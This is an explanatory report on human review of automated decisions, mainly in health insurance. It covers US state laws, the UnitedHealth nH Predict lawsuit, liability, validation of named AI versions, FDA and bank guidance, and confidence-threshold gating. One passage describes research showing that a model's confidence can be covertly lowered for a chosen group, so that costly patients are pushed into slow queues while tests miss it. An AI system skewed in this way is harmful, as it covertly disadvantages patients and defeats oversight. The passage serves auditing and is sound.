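California's law is more specific about who may decide and what they must consider. Under Senate Bill 1120, an AI tool may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity (AGORA, *California SB 1120*, 2024). Only a licensed physician, or another licensed health professional competent in the clinical issues involved, may do so. That professional must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances.

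The law, which took effect in January 2025, also bars a tool from basing its determination solely on data about a group. An insurer could break this rule by using only the average stay of similar patients to decide when to stop paying for a nursing home. The insurer must also periodically review the tool's performance. In *California's SB 1120 Regulates AI in Health Plan Utilization Review*, a law firm's guide, Yoo and Harned read the law as covering requests before, during and after treatment. An insurer may not stop care already under way until the treating doctor has been told of the decision and has agreed to a suitable care plan.

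The ban on delay is harder to apply. Suppose the invented insurer's system approves simple requests at once and puts the others in a queue for a doctor. The system hasn't refused any requests, but it has decided which ones wait. The section on health plans doesn't define delay, but it does limit the wait, generally to five business days once the insurer has the information it needs, and to 72 hours when the patient faces a serious and imminent threat. An insurer that met those limits would have a good argument that the queue was lawful, though a court might disagree.

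Arizona's rule is shorter and doesn't mention AI. Since 1 July 2026, the Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) has required an insurer's medical director to individually review each denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". The Arizona Medical Association, which proposed the bill, describes it in *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) as preventing AI from being the final decision-maker. The wording also covers recommendations from nurses and outside contractors, which makes the rule harder to evade by claiming that the software isn't AI.

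Both laws let insurers automate approvals but require a person to decide denials. California's also requires a person to decide when the insurer modifies a request, such as by approving ten days of care when the doctor asked for twenty. Arizona's doesn't specify whether a partial approval counts as a denial.

Neither law sets a minimum time for review. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had signed off about 300,000 denials in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the process sped up payment for routine tests. A doctor can't read a medical history in 1.2 seconds, so a review like that would be hard to defend under either law. It would be harder to prove a breach if a doctor opened every file for a minute and always agreed with the software. A regulator would need to know which pages the doctor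 opened and how often the doctor disagreed.

Patients' protection also depends on who insures them. Federal law displaces most state insurance rules for private Medicare plans and employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves. The families suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict had Medicare plans, and their case rests on what the company promised in its contracts.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

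UnitedHealth acquired nH Predict when it bought the care-management company naviHealth in 2020 for more than $1 billion. naviHealth's clinical employees worked with the program's estimates while patients were in rehabilitation, so at least on paper, people were involved before patients received notices of when payment would end.

The dispute is about how much freedom those people had. InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge* cites an investigation by the health news site STAT, which drew on internal documents, for the staff target of staying within 1% of the projection. For a single 20-day stay, 1% is about five hours. If managers applied the goal to an average over many patients, an employee could extend one stay only by shortening others. Either way, the employee would have a reason unrelated to the patient to follow the estimate.

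Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* includes a reply from a spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth. The spokesperson said that the tool is a guide that helps staff inform doctors, families and carers about what the patient may need, and that coverage decisions are based on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. That may well describe the company's formal rules accurately. But if STAT's account is right, the staff target is evidence about practice, and a formal rule that leaves decisions to clinicians would not disprove it.

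The complaint also alleges that the tool is wrong more than 90% of the time. That figure comes from denials that patients appealed and won, and appealed cases aren't typical, so it doesn't show that nine in ten of the tool's estimates were wrong.

The families sued in November 2023. In February 2025, the court dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the contract's implied duty of good faith, according to Becker's *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*. The judge then refused UnitedHealth's request to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering. In March 2026, the court ordered the company to disclose internal records, including, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, those on whether it had designed the tool to override doctors' clinical judgment.

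The company also argues in the *Joint Status Report* that federal Medicare law displaces all the claims, that the patients failed to complete the required appeals, and that they sued the wrong party. In August 2026 it sought permission to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, under which courts generally won't award damages that amount to second-guessing a price filed with a regulator. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) argues that the company raised this defence far too late.

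That argument arose because of how the plaintiffs measure part of their loss. They contend that members paid for insurance with a promised claims review, and would have paid less had they known that nH Predict would replace it. The damages would be the difference in price. On this theory, the decision gate is part of what members bought, and they overpaid if it was missing, even before anyone works out which refusals were wrong.

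By mid-August 2026 the court had not decided whether UnitedHealth broke its contracts, or whether the plaintiffs could represent other patients in a class action. The *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) gave the plaintiffs until 14 September to submit expert evidence supporting a class. The *Plaintiffs' Unopposed Motion for Substitution of Parties* (2026), filed in July, asked to replace one plaintiff, William Hull, with the executors of his estate, and three of the other seven plaintiffs were already estates.

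### Who pays when the decision is wrong

At least three parties could have prevented a wrongful refusal: the system's developer, the organisation that deployed it and the person who reviewed the case. A fair law would divide liability among them according to what each controlled, but existing law does so only in part.

The developer controls the design, the testing and the instructions. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, so a person injured by a defective system can claim from its manufacturer without proving negligence. The directive covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data. It would not by itself help someone whose only loss was a refused insurance payment.

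The deployer controls most of the conditions that determine whether review works, because it chooses where to use the system, who reviews its output and how long they get. California lets regulators fine the health plan for breaking the rules on denials, and a deployer that breaches Article 26 of the AI Act can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* notes that if a system causes harm, how closely the deployer followed the provider's instructions will matter.

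Developers and deployers can agree in a contract which of them will pay for a claim, but the victim may still have to find out which company to sue. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists the parent company, an insurance subsidiary and naviHealth as defendants. Although all three belong to one corporate group, the defence has reserved the argument that the families sued the wrong companies.

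It is harder to say how much a reviewer should personally risk. An earlier version of Arizona's law banned AI denials outright and made it unprofessional conduct for a clinician to deny a claim without reviewing it individually. The final law dropped both provisions. The second would have put doctors' licences at risk, giving them a strong reason to refuse to sign files they hadn't read and a good answer to managers who pressed them to hurry. But it would also have punished the employee, even though the employer sets the workload.

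Reviewers can fairly answer for a decision only if they have enough authority over it. The AI Act's list of competence, training, authority and support is a reasonable start, and Arizona's requirement of independent judgment adds that reviewers must be free to disagree. Reviewers also need a way to act on patterns they notice across cases. Suppose a doctor at the invented insurer sees nursing care refused too early for a third patient who lives alone. Overruling that refusal helps one patient, but the doctor also needs to be able to reach someone who can suspend that version of the AI system.

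### The moral crumple zone

Reviewers without such authority can be blamed for failures they couldn't prevent. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compared them to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human in an automated system takes the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A light on the control panel led the operators to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open. They made mistakes, but they were relying on misleading information from a system that others had designed. Another example is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and the crew lost control. The public focused on the pilots' errors, but Elish pointed out that automation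 had left pilots with less practice at flying by hand and then returned control to them at the worst moment.

A later case fits the argument less well. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was looking at a phone. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention but also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. The driver deserved some blame, but was the only one to receive a criminal penalty despite having the least say over how the company ran its tests.

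The hypothetical insurer could create the same problem even if its reviewers were attentive. Full review takes six or seven reviewers, who together miss 160 errors a month, so each signs about 25 wrong decisions a month while working at the expected standard. If the insurer disciplined a reviewer because one of these errors reached a newspaper, it would be punishing bad luck, and its error rate would stay the same.

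One good argument for a named signatory is that, without one, the insurer may tell a patient that the software made the estimate, while the software company says the insurer made the decision. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that when a machine learns to act in ways its makers can't predict, there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible. A signatory fills that gap by accepting responsibility in advance. In California, a written denial to a doctor must include the name of the professional responsible and a direct telephone number, so the doctor can ring and argue before the patient misses any care. A lawyer can also question that person under oath about what they read.

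The reply is convincing about explanation and correction but weaker on blame, because signing a decision doesn't give anyone control they lacked before. An organisation can keep the benefit and avoid most of the unfairness by naming the reviewer as the person who must explain the decision and can change it, while the organisation pays for any harm. Reviewers would then face personal penalties only for what they could have done differently, such as signing a file without opening it when they had time to read it.

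The organisation should also name the people who approved the version, set the reviewers' targets and decided how many reviewers to hire, because they had more control over the number of wrong refusals than any single reviewer. If it doesn't, outsiders may have to sue to learn how a system was meant to work. The families in the UnitedHealth case waited more than two years for the order that made the company disclose internal records about nH Predict.

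## Validating and approving a named version

The person who signs at the release gate answers for one version of a system in one use. To answer for it fairly, they need to know exactly what the testers examined, how it performed and where it failed. The work has six steps:

1. Fix what belongs to the version and what job it will do.
2. Write the pass and fail criteria.
3. Test the version on recent cases from the place where it will work.
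4. Break the results down by group.
5. Have independent experts challenge them.
6. Sign for that version and that use, or refuse.

### What belongs to a version

A version includes its model, instructions, thresholds, data sources, tools and settings such as temperature, which affects how much the outputs vary. An agent also has logic that controls the order of its steps. Bhardwaj (2026) counts both the settings and this logic as part of the agent under test in *AgentAssay*, a method for testing AI agents.

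*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026), one engineer's proposal for licensing AI systems, includes the human review and the means of shutting the system down in its description of what is to be approved. This is sensible, because if the invented insurer tests its system assuming that a doctor reads every refusal, the results don't support using the software without the doctor.

The insurer should record the supplier's exact model identifier rather than "the latest model", which may refer to a different model next month. It should also keep copies of the instructions and settings, so that someone else could rebuild the version and repeat the test.

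### Writing the criteria first

A team that chooses its criteria after seeing the results can nearly always find a measure on which its system did well. The approver should therefore agree to the criteria before testing begins, along with what will happen if the version misses them. The invented insurer might write three:

- The testers must be 95% confident that the version gets fewer than 5% of requests wrong.
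- For each group named in advance, they must be 95% confident that the figure is below 10%. Staff will decide the requests of any group that misses this limit.
- If the version invents a diagnosis in even one case, it fails.

These limits should account for how well the current process works. A version that gets 4% of requests wrong is better than the insurer's staff if they get 7% wrong, but worse if they get 2% wrong.

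Regulators of medical devices also want the criteria in writing beforehand. In *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the US Food and Drug Administration advises manufacturers to commit to recording, and not releasing, any update that fails its criteria. They may repeat the test only if they find that something unrelated to the planned update caused the failure. Without such a rule, a team could keep testing until it got a lucky result.

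### Testing on local and recent cases: the Epic sepsis model

A supplier's test results show how a model performed on the supplier's cases. Epic, a large American maker of health record software, released a model in 2018 to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC measures discrimination, which here means the chance that the model gives a higher score to a random patient who develops sepsis than to a random patient who doesn't. Random scoring would give an AUROC of about 0.5.

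In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of a sepsis prediction model on 38,455 admissions to their own hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the study's alert threshold, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and only 12% of its alerts were right. About 6.6% of the admissions involved sepsis, so the model missed roughly 1,700 cases and raised about 6,100 false alarms.

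A bad result at one hospital doesn't show how the model will perform at another. Patel and colleagues list results from nine hospitals in a later study, which range from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a wider range of 0.47 to 0.83 across outside tests. A hospital had to test the model on its own patients to know how well it worked for them.

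Part of the problem may have been that the model used antibiotic orders as a sign of sepsis. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so an alert at that point adds little. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) mentions this, along with flaws in how Epic defined sepsis when developing the model.

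After outside tests exposed faults in the original, Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits at four health systems, all of which had made that adjustment. It was much better than the original, outperforming it on every measure at every site, with an AUROC between 0.82 and 0.92.

The second version still needs local testing. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan would have to set the alert threshold at 14 and Emory, in Atlanta, at 37. If Michigan used Emory's threshold, it would miss many more cases. At the thresholds that catch 60% of cases, 74% to 87% of flagged patients did not have sepsis, depending on which of the four sites they were at. The study also left out patients who met the definition of sepsis in their first hour without a blood count, because the model can't score them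 reliably. Those patients made up 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases, so a hospital that looked only at the AUROC would overestimate how many patients the model protects.

The results also depend heavily on the measure. At Emory, the second version scored 0.90 when each hospital visit was counted once, but 0.76 when every score the model produced during a stay was counted. Both figures are valid, but 0.76 is closer to what a nurse experiences when the alerts keep coming. A hospital that hadn't chosen its measure beforehand could pick whichever one supported its argument.

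Test cases should also be recent, and the developers must not have trained or adjusted the system on them. The FDA recommends keeping test data away from the developers altogether. It also warns against using the same test repeatedly, because developers learn something about the cases each time. The hypothetical insurer could add new requests and retire old ones for each test.

### How many cases are enough

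Suppose testers check n cases and find no errors. If the true error rate is p and the cases are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find how high p could plausibly be, they set that chance to 5%:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05**

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. So:

**p ≈ 3/n**

If the system makes no errors in 300 test cases, the testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%, because a system with an error rate of 1% or higher would pass all 300 no more than one time in 20. The system may still make errors. At 10,000 requests a month, an error rate just under 1% would mean nearly 100 wrong decisions a month.

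Rare harms need far more cases than most tests contain:

| Error rate to rule out | Clean cases needed | How long the invented insurer takes to receive that many requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | About a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 9 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 3 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2½ years |

Someone must also work out the right answer for every case, which usually takes longer than collecting the case. A single error raises the upper limit on the error rate from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so 300 cases with one error show only that the rate is below about 1.6%. The limit is also higher if the checkers miss some errors.

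Testers can check fewer cases if they know which kind of request to focus on. Suppose the insurer most fears wrongly refusing care to patients who depend on a ventilator, and these patients make 1% of all requests. If testers check 300 of their requests and find no errors, the error rate in that group is probably below 1%. Errors of this kind would then affect fewer than 1 in 10,000 of all requests. Establishing the same limit by sampling all requests at random would take 30,000 cases.

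This method works only for dangers that somebody has thought of. If a rare mistake could kill someone and there aren't enough cases to rule it out, the organisation should keep requiring a person to approve those decisions or restrict what the system can do.

### Groups and independent challenge

Suppose the invented insurer tests its version on 2,000 recent requests and finds 80 errors, a rate of 4%. The testers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 4.8%, so the version meets the first criterion. But 250 of the requests came from patients who live alone, and the version got 20 of those wrong. That error rate is 8%, with an upper limit of 11.3%, which fails the second criterion. The error rate for everyone else was 3.4%.

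Testers can learn little from very small groups. If they find no errors in 300 cases, but only 15 of those involve people with a particular illness, they can conclude only that the error rate for that group is below about 18%. The insurer has to collect more such cases or admit that it doesn't know how well the system works for these people.

The insurer should check the model's performance by age, sex and race, and also by illness, type of request and the hospital that sends the records, because the largest differences may not be demographic. Wong and colleagues found no major differences in the second sepsis model's performance by age, sex, race or ethnicity beyond those associated with how common sepsis was in each group. But the model did worse at the two sites made up only of specialist referral hospitals, where cases tended to be more complex.

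People who didn't build the system should then try to show that the results are wrong. US bank regulators call this "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) describes it as critical analysis by objective experts who have enough knowledge to find faults, enough independence to report them and enough standing to get changes made. An outside consultant may have the knowledge and independence but lack the standing, for example if the insurer's managers can file away the consultant's objections and release the version anyway.

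Challengers can repeat the test with different assumptions, compare the system with a simpler one and read the failures one by one. At the insurer, they might find that the system overlooks notes about whether anyone at home can help the patient. They should also question the answers the test treats as correct. If these are the insurer's past decisions, a system that repeats the insurer's mistakes will look accurate.

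### The signed record

The record should let a stranger work out what the insurer approved and why. This one uses the invented test results:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Version | Care-review system 3.2, with the supplier's exact model identifier, instructions, settings, thresholds, data sources and connected tools |
| Permitted use | Approving up to 14 days of nursing care after a hospital stay, and proposing refusals to a doctor |
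| Criteria | The three limits, with a date before testing began |
| Test cases | 2,000 requests from the past three months that the developers had not seen |
| Results | 80 errors in all, 20 of them among 250 patients who live alone, and no invented diagnoses |
| Known weaknesses | Often overlooks whether the patient has help at home |
| Challenge | The challengers' names, their objections and what the insurer did about each one |
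| Decision | Approved on condition that staff decide all requests from patients who live alone |
| End of approval | After 12 months, or earlier if any part of the version or its use changes |
| Suspension | The names of two people who can stop the system at any time |
| Signature | Name, position and date |

Saparning proposes similar contents, with three possible outcomes: approval, approval with conditions, or denial. It also attaches to the evidence a hash, which is a short code computed from the files that changes if anyone alters them. In a lawsuit, the hash would help show that nobody had rewritten the test results after the system harmed a patient.

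The approval needs to specify the permitted use as carefully as the version. The insurer's doctors might find the system so helpful that they start using it for mental health care, where nobody has tested it. The signed approval wouldn't cover that use, even though the software would be the same.

### When the same case gets different answers

Many AI systems can give different answers to the same request, so a single test run may pass by luck or fail because of a rare error. Bhardwaj proposes running the test many times and calculating a range that probably contains the true success rate. The version passes if the whole range is at or above the required rate and fails if the whole range is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

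Here is Bhardwaj's example of an agent that succeeds in 90% of runs and needs a success rate of at least 85%:

| Runs | Successes | Probable range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 90 | 83% to 95% | Inconclusive |
| 200 | 180 | Just over 85% to about 93% | Pass |

The agent would have passed an ordinary test after 50 runs. In Bhardwaj's scheme, it passes only if the tests have also covered enough of its tools and possible paths. An inconclusive result goes to a person, who could still release the version. For serious decisions, that person should wait for more runs by default, and anyone who releases the version without them should sign for that choice.

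Bhardwaj estimates that testing 50 scenarios 100 times each, at $5 to $15 a run, would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Testers can reduce this cost by stopping as soon as the evidence is clear. In one of Bhardwaj's examples, a fixed test needs about 109 runs, while one that stops early needs on average about 52 if the agent is good enough and 34 if it has become clearly worse. In experiments with five models, stopping early cut the number of runs by 78%.

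Bhardwaj also compares the agent's behaviour between versions, such as which tools it uses and how many steps it takes. This comparison detected 86% of changes in experiments where comparing pass rates detected none. It is useful for flagging changes, but a change in behaviour can be an improvement, so testers still have to check whether the decisions got worse.

Repeated runs don't replace a variety of cases. Running one patient's request 200 times shows how consistently the system handles that request, but it shows almost nothing about other patients' requests. Those 200 runs count as one case under the 3/n rule.

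In *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents*, Kolli, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 50 business questions to an agent at a large online marketplace, three times each, with a faster model and then with a more capable one. The faster model gave up early in 73% of runs, while the more capable one never did. But on 41 of the 50 questions, the more capable model chose different data tables or interpreted the question differently between runs. In one run, it used the wrong source but got within about 0.3% of the right revenue figures, so a check of the final number could easily miss the mistake.

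If the system approves a request on one run and refuses it on the next, that is a warning sign for the insurer, because the patient's care would depend on chance even if the average error rate were acceptable. The insurer could run each test request several times, report how many get different decisions, and send such requests to a doctor.

### Changes that reopen validation

A change should reopen validation if it could alter a decision or make the old test cases unrepresentative. The responses in this table are judgments, and a system that can do serious harm may need more:

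| Change | What may go wrong | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Any output may change | Repeat the full test |
| Reworded instructions | A small edit may affect unrelated cases | Repeat the full test, by computer where possible |
| New threshold | More decisions may take effect without review | Recalculate the results and confirm them on new cases |
| New data source or tool | The system may misread the data or take new actions | Repeat the full test and add cases that use the connection |
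| New use or new group of patients | The old cases no longer represent the work | Write new criteria and collect new cases |
| New rules on what the insurer pays for | Answers that were right are now wrong | Retest with an updated answer key |
| New colours on the screen that patients see | Nothing that affects a decision | Record the change |

A supplier can also change a model without telling the companies that use it. Bhardwaj illustrates this with an agent that sends 93% of customer requests to the right team on Monday but 71% on Wednesday, after such an update. The company finds out when customers complain, while its records still list the version it approved.

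The organisation can reduce this risk by writing a contract that requires a fixed model and advance notice of changes. It should also rerun a standard set of tests regularly, since the supplier may break its promise or make a mistake. By Bhardwaj's formula, the organisation needs about 48 runs before the change and 48 after it to have a 90% chance of noticing a fall from 93% to 71%, and about 3,150 of each to notice a fall from 93% to 91%. A short daily test can therefore catch a large fall but will probably miss a slow decline, which the organisation should look for by monitoring real decisions.

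If a supplier won't keep a model fixed, nobody can approve a named version in any strict sense. The system might still be useful for drafting or for suggestions that a competent person checks, but it shouldn't make serious decisions alone.

### Two official models: banks and medical devices

US bank regulators rely on each bank's judgment. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced their 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2, which keeps the idea of effective challenge. The new guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Under it, banks should test a model more rigorously when it has more influence on important decisions. They should also validate models they buy, even if the supplier keeps the code and data secret, and can do so by comparing the model's outputs with what later happened.

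Validation normally comes before first use, but the guidance allows for a bank to start using a model sooner if it has an urgent business need. The bank should then tell the people concerned about the model's limitations and consider controls such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. This is reasonable in a real emergency, such as when a new kind of fraud is draining customers' accounts. A temporary exception could become permanent, so whoever grants it should set a date on which use of the model stops unless it has passed validation.

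The guidance isn't enforceable, and a bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. It covers conventional credit-scoring models but not generative AI or AI agents, such as an agent that reads and decides loan applications. Regulators tell banks to rely on their own risk management for these systems, whose behaviour is the hardest to predict. The OCC, which regulates national banks, said in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for information about how banks use them.

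The FDA's approach is more detailed and has legal force once a manufacturer adopts it. Normally a manufacturer needs the agency's permission before making a significant change to a medical device. Under a predetermined change control plan, it gets permission for specified future changes when the FDA authorises the device. The agency issued its current version of the advice in August 2025, as Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, report. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) keeps the three parts of the 2024 edition:

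- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is software that monitors patients in intensive care and sounds an alarm when they become unstable. The manufacturer wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The FDA leaves the figures blank, so suppose that the original version detects 90% of dangerous episodes and that the plan allows this rate to fall by at most two percentage points.

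The description of modifications would state the goal of fewer false alarms and the minimum of 88%. The protocol would specify the new data, require separate test cases, and set the statistical test in advance. The impact assessment would compare the benefit of fewer interruptions for nurses with the risk of missed episodes, and explain how the tests control that risk.

Suppose the retrained software raises significantly fewer false alarms and catches 1,790 of 2,000 dangerous episodes, or 89.5%. The lower 95% confidence limit is about 88.3%, so the update passes. The manufacturer can release it without another application, but must document the change, and should tell users and update the device's instructions. If the manufacturer had tested only 200 episodes and the software had caught 179, the rate would still be 89.5%, but the lower limit would be about 85%, and the update would fail because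 too few episodes were tested.

Now suppose the retrained software can also predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to advertise this. The manufacturer needs a new application because the plan covered only detecting a present danger, and its tests can't show whether a prediction is reliable. It would probably also need one if it made the planned change but didn't follow the agreed test method.

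The FDA recommends comparing each update with the original device as well as with the previous version. Otherwise, a device's performance could drop by one percentage point in each of five updates, and each update would look acceptable compared with the version before it. The agency also asks whether the manufacturer can return devices to an earlier version if an update goes wrong.

FDA officials explained in *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for manufacturers, that the plan is optional. But departing from an authorised plan can make a device illegal to sell. An insurer or bank can use the same method without involving the regulator. Its approver can sign a plan for routine updates once, and staff can then release any update that meets the plan's criteria.

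### Does revalidation freeze improvements?

Release gates can also hurt people by delaying improvements. More than 100 healthcare organisations were still using Epic's original sepsis model in August 2025, three years after the better one came out. Wong and colleagues don't say why, but patients there were probably getting worse warnings than the newer model would have given. The EU's exemption for unmodified older systems may have a similar effect.

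Suppose a new version would reduce the invented insurer's error rate from 4% to 3%. Without human review, each month of delay would result in 100 avoidable errors, which would cost $200,000. But a faulty update that doubled the error rate to 8% would add 400 errors a month, which would cost $800,000.

If testing takes a month, and the insurer would otherwise notice a faulty update after a month, testing is worthwhile only when the chance of a fault is above 20%. If testing takes a week, that threshold falls to about 6%. If testing takes a week and a fault would otherwise go unnoticed for three months, the threshold is about 2%. These figures somewhat overstate the case for testing, because they leave out the cost of the test and assume that it catches every faulty update. Since shorter tests lower the threshold, the best answer to the objection is to test faster. The insurer can do this by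 keeping a current set of cases with agreed answers, automating the runs and having the challengers ready before the new version arrives.

Change plans help with improvements that someone can describe in advance, such as retraining on newer records, but they help less when a supplier releases an entirely new model. After its upgrade, Kolli and colleagues' agent became far more likely to answer, but the share of runs in which it made implausible numerical claims also rose from 2% to 10.7%. An insurer that wanted an agent more likely to answer would have to test for implausible claims too.

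## How a confidence threshold sorts decisions

An organisation that can't review every decision can use a confidence threshold to find the ones most likely to be wrong. Outputs that score above the threshold take effect, and the rest go to a person.

Suppose an insurer sets its confidence threshold at 0.95. The system's proposal of ten days of nursing care for one patient scores 0.98, so the approval goes out at once. Its proposal for another patient scores 0.81 and waits for a reviewer. Raising the threshold usually lets fewer errors through, but the system then decides a smaller share of cases on its own and reviewers have more to read.

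### Where scores come from

Developers have at least six ways to produce a score:

- Class probabilities: a program that sorts requests into fixed categories, such as approve, refuse and ask for more records, calculates a probability for each. The highest one is the score.
- Token probabilities: a language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each. Their average is the score.
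- Stated confidence: the developer asks the model to write down how likely its answer is to be right.
- A second model as judge: another model, or the same one in a separate call, reads the question and the answer and estimates the chance that the answer is right.
- Agreement across samples: the model answers the same question several times, and the score is the share of answers that agree.
- A trained probe: developers collect answers that they know to be right or wrong, along with the numbers inside the model when it produced them. They then fit a small formula that predicts from those numbers whether an answer is right.

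Token probabilities measure how predictable the wording was, which is only loosely related to whether the answer is true. Their usefulness also depends on which tokens the developer counts. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, got an AUROC of 0.80 when they averaged over the answer alone. When they included the formatting and an explanatory sentence, which made up four-fifths of the text, the AUROC fell to 0.64.

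Checking agreement across ten answers takes about ten times as much compute as generating one, and it fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. A probe takes little compute, but it needs the model's internal numbers, which companies that rent a model over the internet usually can't see. Those companies can instead train a classifier on the text of questions and answers.

A case can be risky because the evidence is ambiguous or because it is unlike anything in the training data. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, point out that many models can detect only ambiguity. The insurer's system might therefore give a confidence score of 0.98 to a patient whose illness was not in its training data, because it treats the illness as a familiar one. Developers can catch such cases by adding a separate check that measures how much a case differs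 from the training data.

*Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* tested a check of this kind on a program that predicts when a river is too warm for salmon. At ten river stations outside its training data, the program was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. The check flagged every day at these stations, which would have kept the program from acting on bad predictions but required people to review every prediction.

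### Calibration and discrimination

A perfectly calibrated score can still be useless as a gate. In the earlier split of the insurer's monthly requests, 8,000 have an error rate of 1.5% and 2,000 have a rate of 14%. The table compares three scores that the system might produce for these requests.

| Score | On the 8,000 safer requests | On the 2,000 riskier requests | Calibrated? | Can a threshold separate the groups? |
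|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.96 | 0.96 | Yes | No |
| B | 0.985 | 0.86 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.70 | 0.40 | No | Yes |

Score A gives every output the average accuracy, 0.96. It is perfectly calibrated because exactly 96% of the outputs are right. But a threshold below 0.96 lets every output through, and a higher one stops them all. *Calibrated Selective Classification* (Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay, 2022) uses the same kind of constant score to show that a model with no calibration error may not be useful.

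With score B, a threshold of 0.95 sends reviewers the 2,000 riskier requests, which contain 280 of the 400 errors. A random 2,000 requests would contain about 80 errors. Score C sorts the requests just as well if the insurer sets the threshold at 0.5, but anyone who reads its score of 0.70 as a probability will think 30% of the safer decisions are wrong.

Poor calibration is fairly easy to repair. Developers rescale the scores to match results on past cases, for instance by turning every 0.70 into 0.985. This keeps the cases in the same order, so it can't improve discrimination. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, tested this on programs that sort photographs into 100 categories. A common method of rescaling made the scores much better calibrated but barely changed how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. Averaging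 the outputs of five separately trained networks improved that separation more, because it changed the order.

Rabanser and Papernot also compare each score with a perfect ranking, which would place every correct output above every wrong one. With a perfect ranking, the insurer could let 9,600 requests through without an error and send reviewers only the 400 mistakes. No real score will do this, partly because some files don't contain enough information for anyone to be sure.

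Someone could also distort a score deliberately. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) shows that a developer can lower a model's confidence for a chosen group while the model stays accurate overall, and that standard tests have difficulty detecting this. An insurer could use the method to push patients who need expensive care into a slow queue without refusing anyone. A regulator should compare how long different groups wait for review and check whether the system really makes more mistakes on the groups that wait longest.

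Ranking cases is enough if the organisation only wants to review the worst tenth, but sometimes people need the probability itself. Fisch and colleagues give the example of a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. A prediction of no cancer will probably be right, but a doctor who knew the true risk might choose very different care. An organisation also needs a calibrated probability if it sets its threshold from costs.

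### Setting the threshold from costs

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Chow (1957) studied machines that read characters, and assigned weights to correct readings, wrong readings and characters left unread. Under the resulting rule, known as Chow's rule and published in this form in 1970, a system should act alone only when its expected loss from errors is smaller than the loss from handing the case over.

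Suppose a calibrated score s gives the chance that an output is right, and a wrong decision costs L. If the system acts alone, the average loss is (1 − s) × L. A perfect reviewer would remove that loss, at a cost of c for staff time and w for the wait. The system should therefore act alone when:

**(1 − s) × L < c + w**

At the hypothetical insurer, a wrong decision costs $2,000 (L) and a review costs $15, including the cost of the delay. Dividing 15 by 2,000 gives 0.0075, so the system should act alone when its chance of error is below 0.75%, which means a confidence score above 99.25%.

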